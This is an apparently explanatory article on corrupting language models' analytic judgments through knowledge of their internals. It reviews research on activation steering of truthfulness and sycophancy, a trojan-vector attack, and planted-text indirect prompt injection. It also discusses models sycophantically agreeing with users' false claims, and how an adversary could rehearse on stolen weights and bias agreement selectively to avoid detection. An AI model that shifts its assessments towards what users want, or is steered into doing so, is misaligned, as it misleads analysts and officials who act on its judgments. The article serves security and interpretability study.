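# Using knowledge of a model's internals to corrupt its judgments

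## What it means to corrupt a model's judgments

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one fragment at a time, using billions of numbers (its weights) set during training. Most people know these models as chatbots. Organisations also use them to make assessments, such as how far a set of reports supports a conclusion, what the public told a ministry in a consultation, or which mark an essay deserves. Such uses, in which people act on the model's assessments, are *analytic deployments*.

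*Judgment corruption* means making a model's assessment wrong, biased or over-agreeable while its output still looks like normal work. States planted documents to mislead each other's analysts long before there were computers, but with a language model, anyone who holds the weights can also examine its inner workings. Researchers have found patterns inside models that go with truthfulness or flattery, and they can strengthen or weaken those patterns. They disagree about whether this knowledge would help an adversary who can only send the model text. Some see the ability to control a model from the inside as evidence of a real weakness. Critics reply that it reveals little about what text can do, and others add that ordinary text corrupts judgments well enough without knowledge of a model's internals.

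Suppose a model reads forty reports on a foreign factory and estimates the probability that the factory makes missile parts. Its estimate from honest reports is 30%, and an adversary wants to raise it to 60%. That would change the odds from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, one new fact would justify the same change if it were 3.5 times as likely to turn up when the factory makes missile parts as when it does not. Facts of that strength are common in analysis, so an estimate of 60% would not be suspicious in itself. But it would change the model's answer from "probably not" to "probably", which may change a decision.

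### The difference from a jailbreak

Most public discussion of attacks on language models concerns jailbreaks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's output, for instance by suppressing its refusals. "Direct" means the attacker is the system's main user and types the prompt. A successful jailbreak is visible in the answer. If the rule forbids instructions for making a weapon and the answer contains them, anyone who knows the rule can see the breach without knowing anything else about the case. A second model can often detect it too, and the NIST taxonomy lists classifiers that screen inputs and outputs for harmful content among the defences.

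An answer of 60% on the factory breaks no rule. It has the same layout and citations as an answer of 30% would, and it contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to catch. Detecting the fault requires comparing the answer with either the truth or the same model's answer to a clean input.

A single estimate can be compared with the truth or with the model's estimate on clean inputs, but the truth is less useful. Even if it later emerges whether the factory made missile parts, either outcome is compatible with both 30% and 60%, so showing a bias would take a long record of forecasts. The clean-input comparison is more direct. An experimenter runs the model on the honest reports alone, runs it again with the adversary's text included, and compares the estimates. Because a model's answers usually vary somewhat from run to run, both conditions need repeated runs so that a drift from 28% to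 33% isn't mistaken for an attack. The experimenter can make this comparison because they know which text was planted. The people who run a deployed system don't, which is one reason silent errors are hard to notice.

The two yardsticks also distinguish between cases that could all be called "corruption". If the adversary plants a well-forged invoice for missile casings and the figure rises to 60%, the model has handled the evidence soundly, since a careful human analyst would have raised their estimate too. If the planted text contains nothing that bears on the factory and the figure still rises to 60%, the fault is in the model. An intermediate case is text that contains weak evidence, worded so that the model treats it as strong. All three cases fit the definition because each produces a wrong assessment that looks ordinary. Knowledge of the model's internals matters most when the evidence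 doesn't justify the change, because a good forgery can fool both people and models without it.

A model shows *sycophancy* when it shifts its answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, regardless of the evidence. For example, the model is sycophantic if its estimate rises from 30% to 45% on the same forty reports when an analyst mentions that she has suspected the factory for years. An adversary might try to strengthen this tendency instead of pushing the model towards a particular number. The errors would then point in different directions for different analysts, and each analyst would find that the model agreed with her.

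### Its place among the goals of attack

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's goal. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals, and the factory example includes a version of each.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | In the factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To deny others timely and consistent use of the system | The model stalls or returns an empty answer |
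| Integrity violation | To make the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker | The estimate comes out at 60% |
| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information about the model or from the material it handles | Passages from the confidential reports leak out |
| Misuse enablement | To get round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use | The model writes out missile designs that its owner had barred |

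Jailbreaks usually serve misuse, whereas judgment corruption is a kind of integrity violation. According to the taxonomy, integrity violations let attackers exploit the trust people place in these systems for research and similar tasks, and the changes in behaviour may be too subtle for the end user to notice. Its examples include wrong summaries of sources, answers specified by the attacker and the suppression of particular sources. The category is broader than judgment corruption, since it also includes attacks that hijack an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to carry out the attacker's task, and attacks that send a chatbot's users to fraudulent websites. Those attacks end in an action or a click that somebody can trace, whereas a corrupted assessment goes into a briefing and a person who believes it acts on it later.

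*Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same four goals under slightly different names. The closest to the present subject is integrity compromise, defined as manipulating a model into incorrect or biased outputs. The paper argues for sorting attacks by objective because defenders who know only the techniques miss what the attacker wants. This is especially relevant here because the same technique can serve several goals. In the NIST taxonomy, prompt injection, which smuggles instructions into a model's input, appears under all four. An attacker may even use jailbreaking methods to displace a model's instructions and then falsify a summary. A jailbreak and a corrupted judgment therefore differ in their aims and visible results, but the text used to produce them could look much the same.

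*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, classifies threats by the older computer security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability instead of by four goals. The triad has no separate category for misuse, so it is debatable where jailbreaks belong. Judgment corruption falls under integrity in both schemes.

Judgment corruption also has a precedent in research on image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and researchers especially value changes that people don't notice. Even when the change is hidden, a person who looks at the sign can tell immediately that the classifier is wrong. Errors caused by judgment corruption are harder to spot, because nobody can glance at forty reports and see that they support a figure of 30%. This is true even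 when the planted text would look odd to anyone who read it.

### What the adversary holds and what it can touch

The adversary has a copy of the model's weights on its own computers and can do whatever it likes with that copy. The analysts' model runs elsewhere, and the adversary can reach it only through text that enters the model's *context*, the material the model reads before it answers. That text could come from a report that a source passes on or a web page that the system retrieves.

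The obvious way to get a proprietary model's weights is to steal them. If the developer has released the weights publicly, an attacker can download them. Reconstructing the weights by sending the model many queries is much less likely to work. Vassilev and colleagues report a result that exact extraction is impossible and that building even a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general, although researchers have used queries to recover parts of production language models, including one projection layer.

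*White-box access* is access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), while *black-box access* is access only to its inputs and outputs. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also requires knowledge of the training data, so strictly speaking, a thief with only the weights is a "gray-box" attacker. For this question, the weights and activations are what matter. The adversary has white-box access to the copy but less than black-box access to the deployed model, because it may never see the model's answers. NIST calls this capability "resource control", the power to alter documents or web pages that a model will read. Planting instructions in such material is an *indirect prompt injection*, and the victim is often the system's main user.

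Text can corrupt a model's judgment because language models receive data and instructions through one channel. A database can keep a command separate from the records it operates on, but a language model receives the analyst's question and the forty reports as one long string. A sentence in report 17 may therefore act as an instruction even though the analyst meant it as data. Planted text does not need to contain an instruction, because a slanted account of the factory also enters the context and affects the estimate.

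The copy would mainly let the adversary rehearse. An adversary who cannot see the analysts' screen gets no feedback from the real system, but it can put a draft report into the copy, read the estimate, and revise the draft as often as it likes. None of this appears in the deployer's logs. The adversary can also use the copy to look at activations and calculate how a change in the input would alter them. The NIST taxonomy treats such knowledge as an advantage in itself, because even an attacker who cannot modify a system may need access to its parameters to mount the stronger attacks. It also describes model extraction as often a step towards other attacks.

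These are general statements about machine learning, and neither shows that stolen weights help to corrupt a language model's assessments. The taxonomy notes that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case, and it calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. The attacker also can't learn from the copy how the analysts word their question, which other reports will sit beside the planted one, or what standing instructions the deployer has written. The deployer may have trained the model further since the theft. A text that moves the copy from 30% to 60% in rehearsal might therefore meet rather different conditions when the deployed model reads it.

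### Analytic deployments in use

The factory example imitates intelligence analysis, where agencies have begun to discuss their use of AI publicly. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he added that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and planned to put AI "coworkers" in its analytic platforms. He said they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", but would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the coworkers will arrive within two years and describes the first report as written with no human involvement, a stronger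 claim than Defense One attributes to Ellis. Neither account names the model or the subject of the report.

The coworkers are still only planned, but military use may already be further along. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, relays a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments during strikes on Iran. Officials stress that people remain in charge. In the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), director John Ratcliffe insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow". Human control protects against a machine that acts by itself, but it protects less well against a corrupted judgment, because the officer who decides has the model's 60% estimate to consider.

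The British government has published more detail about Consult, a civilian tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Its first live use was on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects Consult to be used on major consultations, some of which draw tens or hundreds of thousands of responses, without officials reading every response, according to its release *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Officials will still use a dashboard to review the themes and how the tool has sorted responses into them. Anyone can therefore put text into the model's context simply by answering a consultation.

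Evaluations of Consult use the F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives Consult 0.76 on the Scottish consultation, which had 2,000 responses, and 0.79 and 0.82 on a later call for views by the Independent Water Commission. Human reviewers, compared with one another on the water responses, reached 0.74, so the tool agreed with people somewhat better than people agreed among themselves. But these scores measure agreement on the responses as received, and where reviewers differ this much, a modest number of responses pushed into the wrong theme would look like ordinary disagreement. Models that grade other models' work and agents that analyse data are also analytic deployments,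 and researchers have attacked both.

### Activations, directions and steering

The claim that an adversary could use a model's internals depends on a few ideas from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of *layers*, typically several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by using the lists of earlier tokens, so the numbers for the word "factory" in report 17 come to reflect what the previous sixteen reports contained. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token, and this step produces the "30" in the estimate.

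An *activation* r is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes at a given layer and token. In current models r has thousands of entries, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* is a line in this space along which some property varies. If the points for true statements tend to lie towards one end of a line and those for false statements towards the other, researchers call the line a truth direction. Such a direction is a pattern across thousands of numbers, which need not mean anything individually.

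One way to find a direction is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The researcher collects statements known to be true or false, records r for each, and fits a set of weights, one for each entry of r, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. If it classifies them correctly, this shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

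A probe requires the researcher to choose a property beforehand, whereas *sparse autoencoder features* are learned first and labelled afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, often tens of thousands or more. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will stand for a single concept. People or other models then look at the passages on which a feature is most active and give it a name such as "expressions of doubt". These names are hypotheses and may be wrong.

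*Steering* goes beyond reading. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The commonest recipe for such a vector needs only two sets of examples, one with the trait of interest and one without it:

v = (mean of r over examples with the trait) − (mean of r over examples without the trait)

The researcher then picks a layer and, as the model works through a new text, replaces the activation r there with

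r + λv

where λ is a number that sets the strength. A positive λ pushes the model towards the trait, a negative one pushes it away, and a λ that is too large tends to produce gibberish.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the mean activation was (2.0, 1.0) on passages that treat a claim as established and (0.5, 0.6) on passages that treat it as doubtful. The difference is v = (1.5, 0.4). If the model's activation on the factory question is (1.0, 0.8), steering with λ = 1 moves it to (2.5, 1.2), past the average for established claims. If the estimate then rises from 30% to 60%, the experimenter has evidence that v affects the judgment and isn't just correlated with it, which a probe alone could not have provided.

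The evidence would still not establish what v represents. Subtracting the means keeps whatever differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the passages about established claims also happened to be longer or more formal, v contains length or formality along with belief. Researchers reduce this problem by pairing examples that differ as little as possible apart from the trait, and by testing the vector on new examples.

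The adversary can choose v and λ and carry out the addition on its own copy of the model. It cannot access r in the deployed model, so it can change the activations there only through the words of a report.

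## The view that internal control of judgments is a real weakness

Some researchers treat control over a model's activations as evidence of a security problem. They argue that a model's judgments depend on internal variables, such as how strongly its activations mark a claim as true or how much they reflect the user's opinion, and that anyone with the weights can find and change these variables. That person would therefore know what a planted text has to change, while someone without the weights could only try different wordings.

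The fullest defence of the general principle is about auditors rather than attackers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who can only query a model covers a tiny part of the possible inputs, and so can find failures but can't rule them out. White-box access adds gradients, which are calculations of how the output would respond to a small change in any number inside the model. With gradients, the auditor can compute which way to alter an input instead of guessing. They also point out that many black-box attacks are indirect white-box attacks. The attacker works out an input on an open model and then tries it on the closed one, and several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Those attacks were jailbreaks, but the reasoning would apply equally to a search for text that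 shifts an estimate.

Sycophancy is one example of what internals can reveal. Suppose an auditor fears that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. Querying the model can only turn up examples of this. If a probe could not tell from the activations which kind of user was present, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to the user's politics. An adversary who wants sycophantic answers can run the same test. If the probe succeeds, it shows where the model holds the information that those answers would draw on.

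A reasonable objection to this view is that steering experiments put a model into a condition its users never create, so the results may not reflect how it behaves in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, describes black-box results as valuable because they do reflect this. Steering experiments can still show whether the first two steps of the argument hold.

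### Control of truthfulness

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer while its output is wrong. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and trained probes on LLaMA 7B's attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time. They reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy and the accuracy of the model's written answers. That comparison favours the probes, because guessing would classify half the answers correctly and written answers have no such baseline, but the activations still held information that the model's answers did not reflect.

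Li and colleagues then steered the model by shifting the most accurate heads towards the truthful side as it wrote. The truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Changing the variable changed the answers, which supports the first step of the argument. The steering also made the model somewhat less helpful. A model that replies "I have no comment" to everything never states a falsehood, so they had to choose a steering strength that kept the answers informative.

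Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied a simpler method to seven behaviours. Each pair of examples used the same multiple-choice question, ending in two different answer letters. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for hallucination (inventing facts) raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The sycophancy vector had little effect. Adding it slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.56. In free conversation, however, when a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller 7B model called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and explained the drawbacks with it subtracted.

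Later methods based on the same idea have larger effects. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares eight of them on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Without steering, 50.6% of the model's TruthfulQA answers were true. The paper's method, which borrows from control theory, raised that to 73.2%. Inference-time intervention had no visible effect on this model, although it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 47.4% to 59.1%, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

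*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also reports gains in truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with general ability almost intact. The sample was small, since 81 questions had to cover both building the steering vector and testing it. But the gains appeared even when the researchers steered only the prompt's tokens and not the model's answer. This is relevant to the threat because the prompt is where an outsider could insert text.

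Most of this work tries to make models more truthful. An adversary could in principle do the reverse by making λ negative, though the sycophancy scores for Llama 2 13B show that a vector may not work equally well in both directions. Wang and Shu (2023) tested the harmful direction in *Trojan Activation Attack*. They built vectors by contrasting a model's good answers with bad ones, some of them from a less carefully trained related model, and added these vectors while the model ran. In four tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative fell by an average of 10.68 percentage points. For Llama 2 7B, it fell from 65.5% to 55.3% on free-form questions, and the larger 13B and 70B versions lost about as much.

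The average combines two kinds of damage. In three of the tests, the share of true answers fell by 7 to 13 points, which is the kind of damage that matters here. In the fourth, the share of informative answers from Vicuna fell from 55% to about 8%, which explains nearly all of the largest drop in the set. In the NIST scheme, this failure is closer to an availability breakdown than to a corrupted judgment, and a user would soon notice it.

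Wang and Shu's attacker also has more power than the adversary in the factory example. This attacker takes an open model, adds the vectors, and offers the result to the public through a web service or a model-sharing site. The weights remain as the developer released them, and users have no odd prompt to find. An agency that adopted such a model would face the problem the experiment demonstrates. For an adversary who can only plant text, the experiment supports the first two steps of the argument but does not settle the third.

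TruthfulQA limits what we can conclude from all these results. Li and colleagues stress that it tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions and doesn't cover the full meaning of truth. Estimating a probability from forty conflicting reports is a different task. Some truth directions even reverse as the context changes, a problem that a later section examines.

### Agreement with true claims and with false ones

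When a model repeats a user's answer, only the facts of the case show whether the model was right or merely compliant. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the two kinds of agreement also look the same inside the model.

They built nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city belongs to or how a word translates. In each item, a user states an answer, which may be right or wrong. They counted it as *sycophantic agreement* if the model agreed with a user who said that 18 − 12 is 5, and as *genuine agreement* if it agreed with a user who said 6. They also varied whether the reply contained exaggerated praise of the user, and counted such praise as sycophantic whether or not the user's claim was right. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when no user offered an opinion,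 so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for deference.

They computed a difference of means, like v above, for each behaviour, dataset and layer. They then extracted the main direction the nine datasets shared and compared behaviours by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In layers 2 to 10, sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine began to fall around layer 10, was about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose part of the way back after layer 30. The cosine between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

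The early layers thus carry a general signal of agreement, and the middle layers separate agreement with truths from agreement with errors. The researchers also measured how well each direction ranked examples of the behaviour it represents above other examples, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the scores for the two kinds of agreement were around 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30, which fits this reading. The same geometry appeared in four other models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters.

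Two directions can differ without the model using them separately, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along each one and measured all three behaviours. They tried to increase sycophantic agreement and praise, and to reduce genuine agreement because the unsteered model already agreed with every correct claim. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

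| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These averages include layers where steering had little effect, and in Qwen3-30B the effects began only around layer 20. Steering produced a substantial and selective change in 11% to 63% of layers, depending on the model and the behaviour. It was least selective for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where the side effect was nearly 8 points. When the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours before steering, the target behaviour still changed independently of the others.

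The results weakened on tests harder than sums and capital cities. On TruthfulQA questions in which the user suggests an answer, the unsteered Qwen3-30B already endorsed misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour about 4.5 times as much as it changed the others, but this required a coefficient of 32, whereas 4 had counted as strong on the simple datasets. Sycophantic and genuine agreement remained separable on SYCON-Bench, where a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns, but the effect was modest. Steering sycophantic agreement made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier on a scale from 0 to 5, while steering genuine agreement moved the same measure by only 0.02.

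An adversary would value this selectivity because it makes the attack harder to detect. If a text or a vector made a model agree with everything, an analyst who tested it with a deliberate mistake would catch the fault at once, and one who noticed it approving two contradictory claims might too. A cruder disturbance might also damage normal agreement, so that the model began to dispute things its users knew to be true. If only agreement with false claims rises, the model behaves as before whenever the analyst is right. It fails only when she is wrong, and because she doesn't know when that is, its agreement looks to her like confirmation. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge the danger in their remarks on ethics, warning that people could use such techniques to make models "more manipulatively agreeable".

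*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a less clean separation. It steered with a difference-of-means vector that its data had linked to sycophancy, and concluded that the direction mostly captured agreement in general. The intervention was meant to reduce sycophancy, but on hard factual questions it also reduced agreement with correct claims, by 30% when the prompt was neutral and by 3% when it was casual. The results most likely differ from those of Vennemeyer and colleagues because the researchers built their vectors differently. A contrast between sycophantic and other replies will also capture general agreement unless the examples hold it constant, as Vennemeyer and colleagues' nine datasets did. An adversary would need similarly controlled data to steer sycophancy separately from general agreement.

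*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* also reports that the model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt had a casual tone, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it was expert. Prompts in analytic deployments are much closer to neutral or expert in tone, so a weakness measured in casual conversation may be far smaller in the setting an adversary cares about.

### Facts, opinions and personas

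Intelligence assessments often concern questions whose answers cannot yet be verified. If models represent deference to opinions differently from sycophancy about established facts, an adversary who studies only the factual kind may learn little about such cases. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the two in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. Their final datasets, one factual and one opinion-based, held 1,000 conversations each, half of them sycophantic. In the sycophantic factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim and then validates it after the user pushes back. In the sycophantic opinion conversations, the assistant first takes a neutral position and then adopts the user's view as its own.

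How closely factual and opinion sycophancy were linked internally depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine of +0.84, and each vector steered the other kind of sycophancy about as well as that kind's own vector did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11. The factual vector moved factual sycophancy by 22 points and the opinion vector moved opinion sycophancy by 59, but swapping the vectors reduced these effects to 11 and 19 points. Baez and colleagues also trained probes on factual sycophancy and applied them to opinions. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, the probe's score fell by 0.07 in Gemma and by 0.30 in Llama, where it scored only 0.61.

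In Llama, the researchers could reduce sycophancy further by using the two vectors separately than by combining them. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy they reached with acceptable responses was 7% with separate vectors and 14% with the combined vector. Baez and colleagues caution that their two datasets may still differ in incidental ways, which would make the directions seem more distinct than they are. Even so, an adversary with the weights would learn whether one attack on this particular model would affect both facts and opinions, which they could not learn from any general theory.

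Persona vectors, a method Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate much of the work of building such contrasts by hand. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method. In its version, the researcher writes five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for a character trait and the other for its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of instruction, and the difference in mean activations gives the vector. A judge model then scores how strongly the trait appears in answers to 20 new questions. The traits include sycophancy and hallucination, so someone who can describe a bias in a few sentences can try to obtain a direction for it.

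This convenience reduces precision. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which uses persona vectors, defines sycophancy as emphasising "praise and agreement", but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that these two behaviours lie on separate axes. They explain that the broader vector still works because a difference of means overlaps with the direction of each concept that its labels mix together, so it shifts several of them at once. An adversary who used such a vector would get flattery along with the false agreement, and flattery would look strange in an intelligence assessment.

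Different directions can also produce the same change. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for personas of doubt and scrutiny to reduce sycophancy. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), these vectors achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a purpose-built sycophancy vector and preserved accuracy when the user was right. Yet they pointed in a largely different direction from the sycophancy vector. A defender who monitored only the sycophancy direction might therefore miss an attack that made the model less inclined to doubt.

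An attacker who wants a subtle effect also needs to control its size. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, using sparse autoencoder features. They had a model rewrite each neutral answer in steps, three towards sycophancy and three away from it, and kept only the features whose activity rose steadily with each step. The resulting score measures how sycophantic an answer is, not just whether it is sycophantic. They report that steering with these features made Llama 3.1 8B less sycophantic than any comparable baseline did. The features' automatic labels were a weaker guide, and an attacker who relied on them would have missed a feature that tracked sycophancy but was labelled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities".

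### Uneven effects and damaged output

In these studies, steering can fail on many individual inputs even when it works on average. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured the effect of steering on individual inputs across many datasets. Steering raised the average preference for the target answer, but 29% to 43% of all samples moved the opposite way, depending on the type of prompt used to create the vector. On the six datasets that responded worst, around half of the samples moved the opposite way.

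Steering can move some inputs the wrong way, which matters more for some attacks than others. An attacker who wants to bias thousands of consultation responses can tolerate this because the average still moves, but one who wants to raise a single estimate from 30% to 60% would run a serious risk of lowering it. Rehearsing on a copy reduces that risk for an attacker who expects the deployed model to see much the same input. The 2025 study also found that steering works better, and moves fewer inputs the wrong way, when the differences between paired examples all point in similar directions. Anyone with the weights can check how similar the directions are, and low similarity is a warning sign.

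Some of the unevenness comes more from the task than from the model. A 2026 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier tests by Tan and colleagues on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. Part of the variation came from the models' preference for particular answer letters, such as A over B, not the behaviour itself. Vectors also carried over best to new prompts when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. An attacker would therefore do better to strengthen an existing tendency, such as the sycophancy found in many models, than to create a new one.

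A direction that a probe can read may also be useless for steering. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Probes could detect this throughout the network, but steering worked only at a few attention heads in the middle layers. It did not work with directions from the main stream of activations, where most of the studies above intervened. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* found no usable direction of this kind in either of its models. Anyone relying on results such as Vennemeyer and colleagues', including an attacker, would therefore need to check them on each new model first.

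The other limit is how strongly a vector can be applied. Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of multipliers because both human readers and a judge model found that large ones degraded the text. In the 2026 comparison of truthfulness methods, ActAdd, one of the simplest ways to add a vector, raised Gemma-2-2B's share of true answers from 50.6% to 67.9%. It also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 51.9% to 35.3%, and guessing would earn about 25%. The control-theory method improved truthfulness more and lowered the exam score by only about 3 points.

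Such losses matter more for a corrupted judgment than for a jailbreak. Someone who wants forbidden instructions may accept clumsy prose around them, but an assessment has to pass as normal work. The newer methods suggest that good engineering can avoid most of the damage. But they work by setting exactly how far to push at each point inside the network, and someone writing a planted report doesn't have that much control.

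### From the internal variable to the text

The third step of the argument is that an attacker who knows these variables can work out what to write. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing how that could work in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They gave five models of about 8 billion parameters exam questions together with a wrong answer from a fictitious expert. They then used gradients to score how much each token in the prompt pushed the model towards its choice. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, the text about the expert provided a larger share of the support for answers that followed the expert than for correct answers. Within that text, the assertion itself had more influence than the expert's credentials.

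The researchers obtained this information about words from the model's internals. They then built a steering vector from the influential tokens and reduced the rate of deference from 96% to 25% in the strongest case. The drop shows that particular words influence the model through a state that researchers can locate and change. It doesn't show that the model answered correctly whenever it didn't defer, because a wrong answer that differed from the expert's also counted as a success.

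An outsider could have learned much of the practical lesson without gradients. Nguyen and colleagues found that deference rose in all five models, by up to 9.9 points, when the expert's claim came after the question instead of before it, and that several experts were more persuasive than one. Anyone who can submit prompts and read the answers can discover both facts by trial and error. Access to the weights helps explain the effect and would save an attacker some time. A later section examines whether it also leads to texts that trial and error would miss, using searches aimed directly at internal targets.

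Wording also affects a model's internal variables in more than one way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared kinds of social pressure and found that each shifted the activations along different directions. Flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophancy, group pressure worked through different directions than flattery, and moral language reduced sycophancy. This partly supports the threat argument, because ordinary language does move these variables, but an attacker who has found a direction must still discover which kind of wording affects it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that earlier research had not identified the individual components that carry a stated opinion through the network, or tested whether different forms of opinion use the same ones. An attacker could therefore learn more from that research about which directions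 to target than about how wording affects them.

A thief's copy may also be out of date. It might still be useful, because Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, report that directions found early in training still steered the finished models in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. Huang and Cai's own results are less favourable to the thief. They followed 30 families of training runs through 741 saved versions. In each version, they inserted a verdict on a short moral story as though the model had given it, then measured whether a user's objection made the model abandon it. They wanted to predict which stories the finished model would yield on, beyond what its behaviour without pressure already revealed.

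For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from a late version of the same model removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a sibling trained differently from the same base. Internal activations improved the predictions, but those from a sibling were never as good as those from the model's own late version. Two models can share a general direction for sycophancy and still be sycophantic on different questions. An adversary with the exact or nearly exact weights would therefore have a real advantage over one with a related public model, but would lose much of it if the deployer trained the model substantially further.

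Casper and colleagues argue that internal attacks also matter because concepts that are hard to reach through inputs may be easy to reach in the activations. An auditor who attacks the activations can therefore uncover failures that no test prompt happened to trigger. In image models, robustness to internal attacks has effectively indicated robustness to input attacks. Testing with internal attacks gives an auditor a sensible margin of safety, because a model that withstands the stronger attack should withstand the weaker one. But a model that fails when someone edits its activations may still be safe from every text an adversary could write, and critics can now cite a proof that steering usually produces internal states that no prompt can.

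## The view that steering does not show what text can do

Steering moves a model out of the internal state that its prompt produced and into another one. The steering experiments described so far don't show whether any prompt would have produced that second state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that under assumptions they consider realistic, almost certainly no prompt would. They therefore warn researchers not to treat successful steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts.

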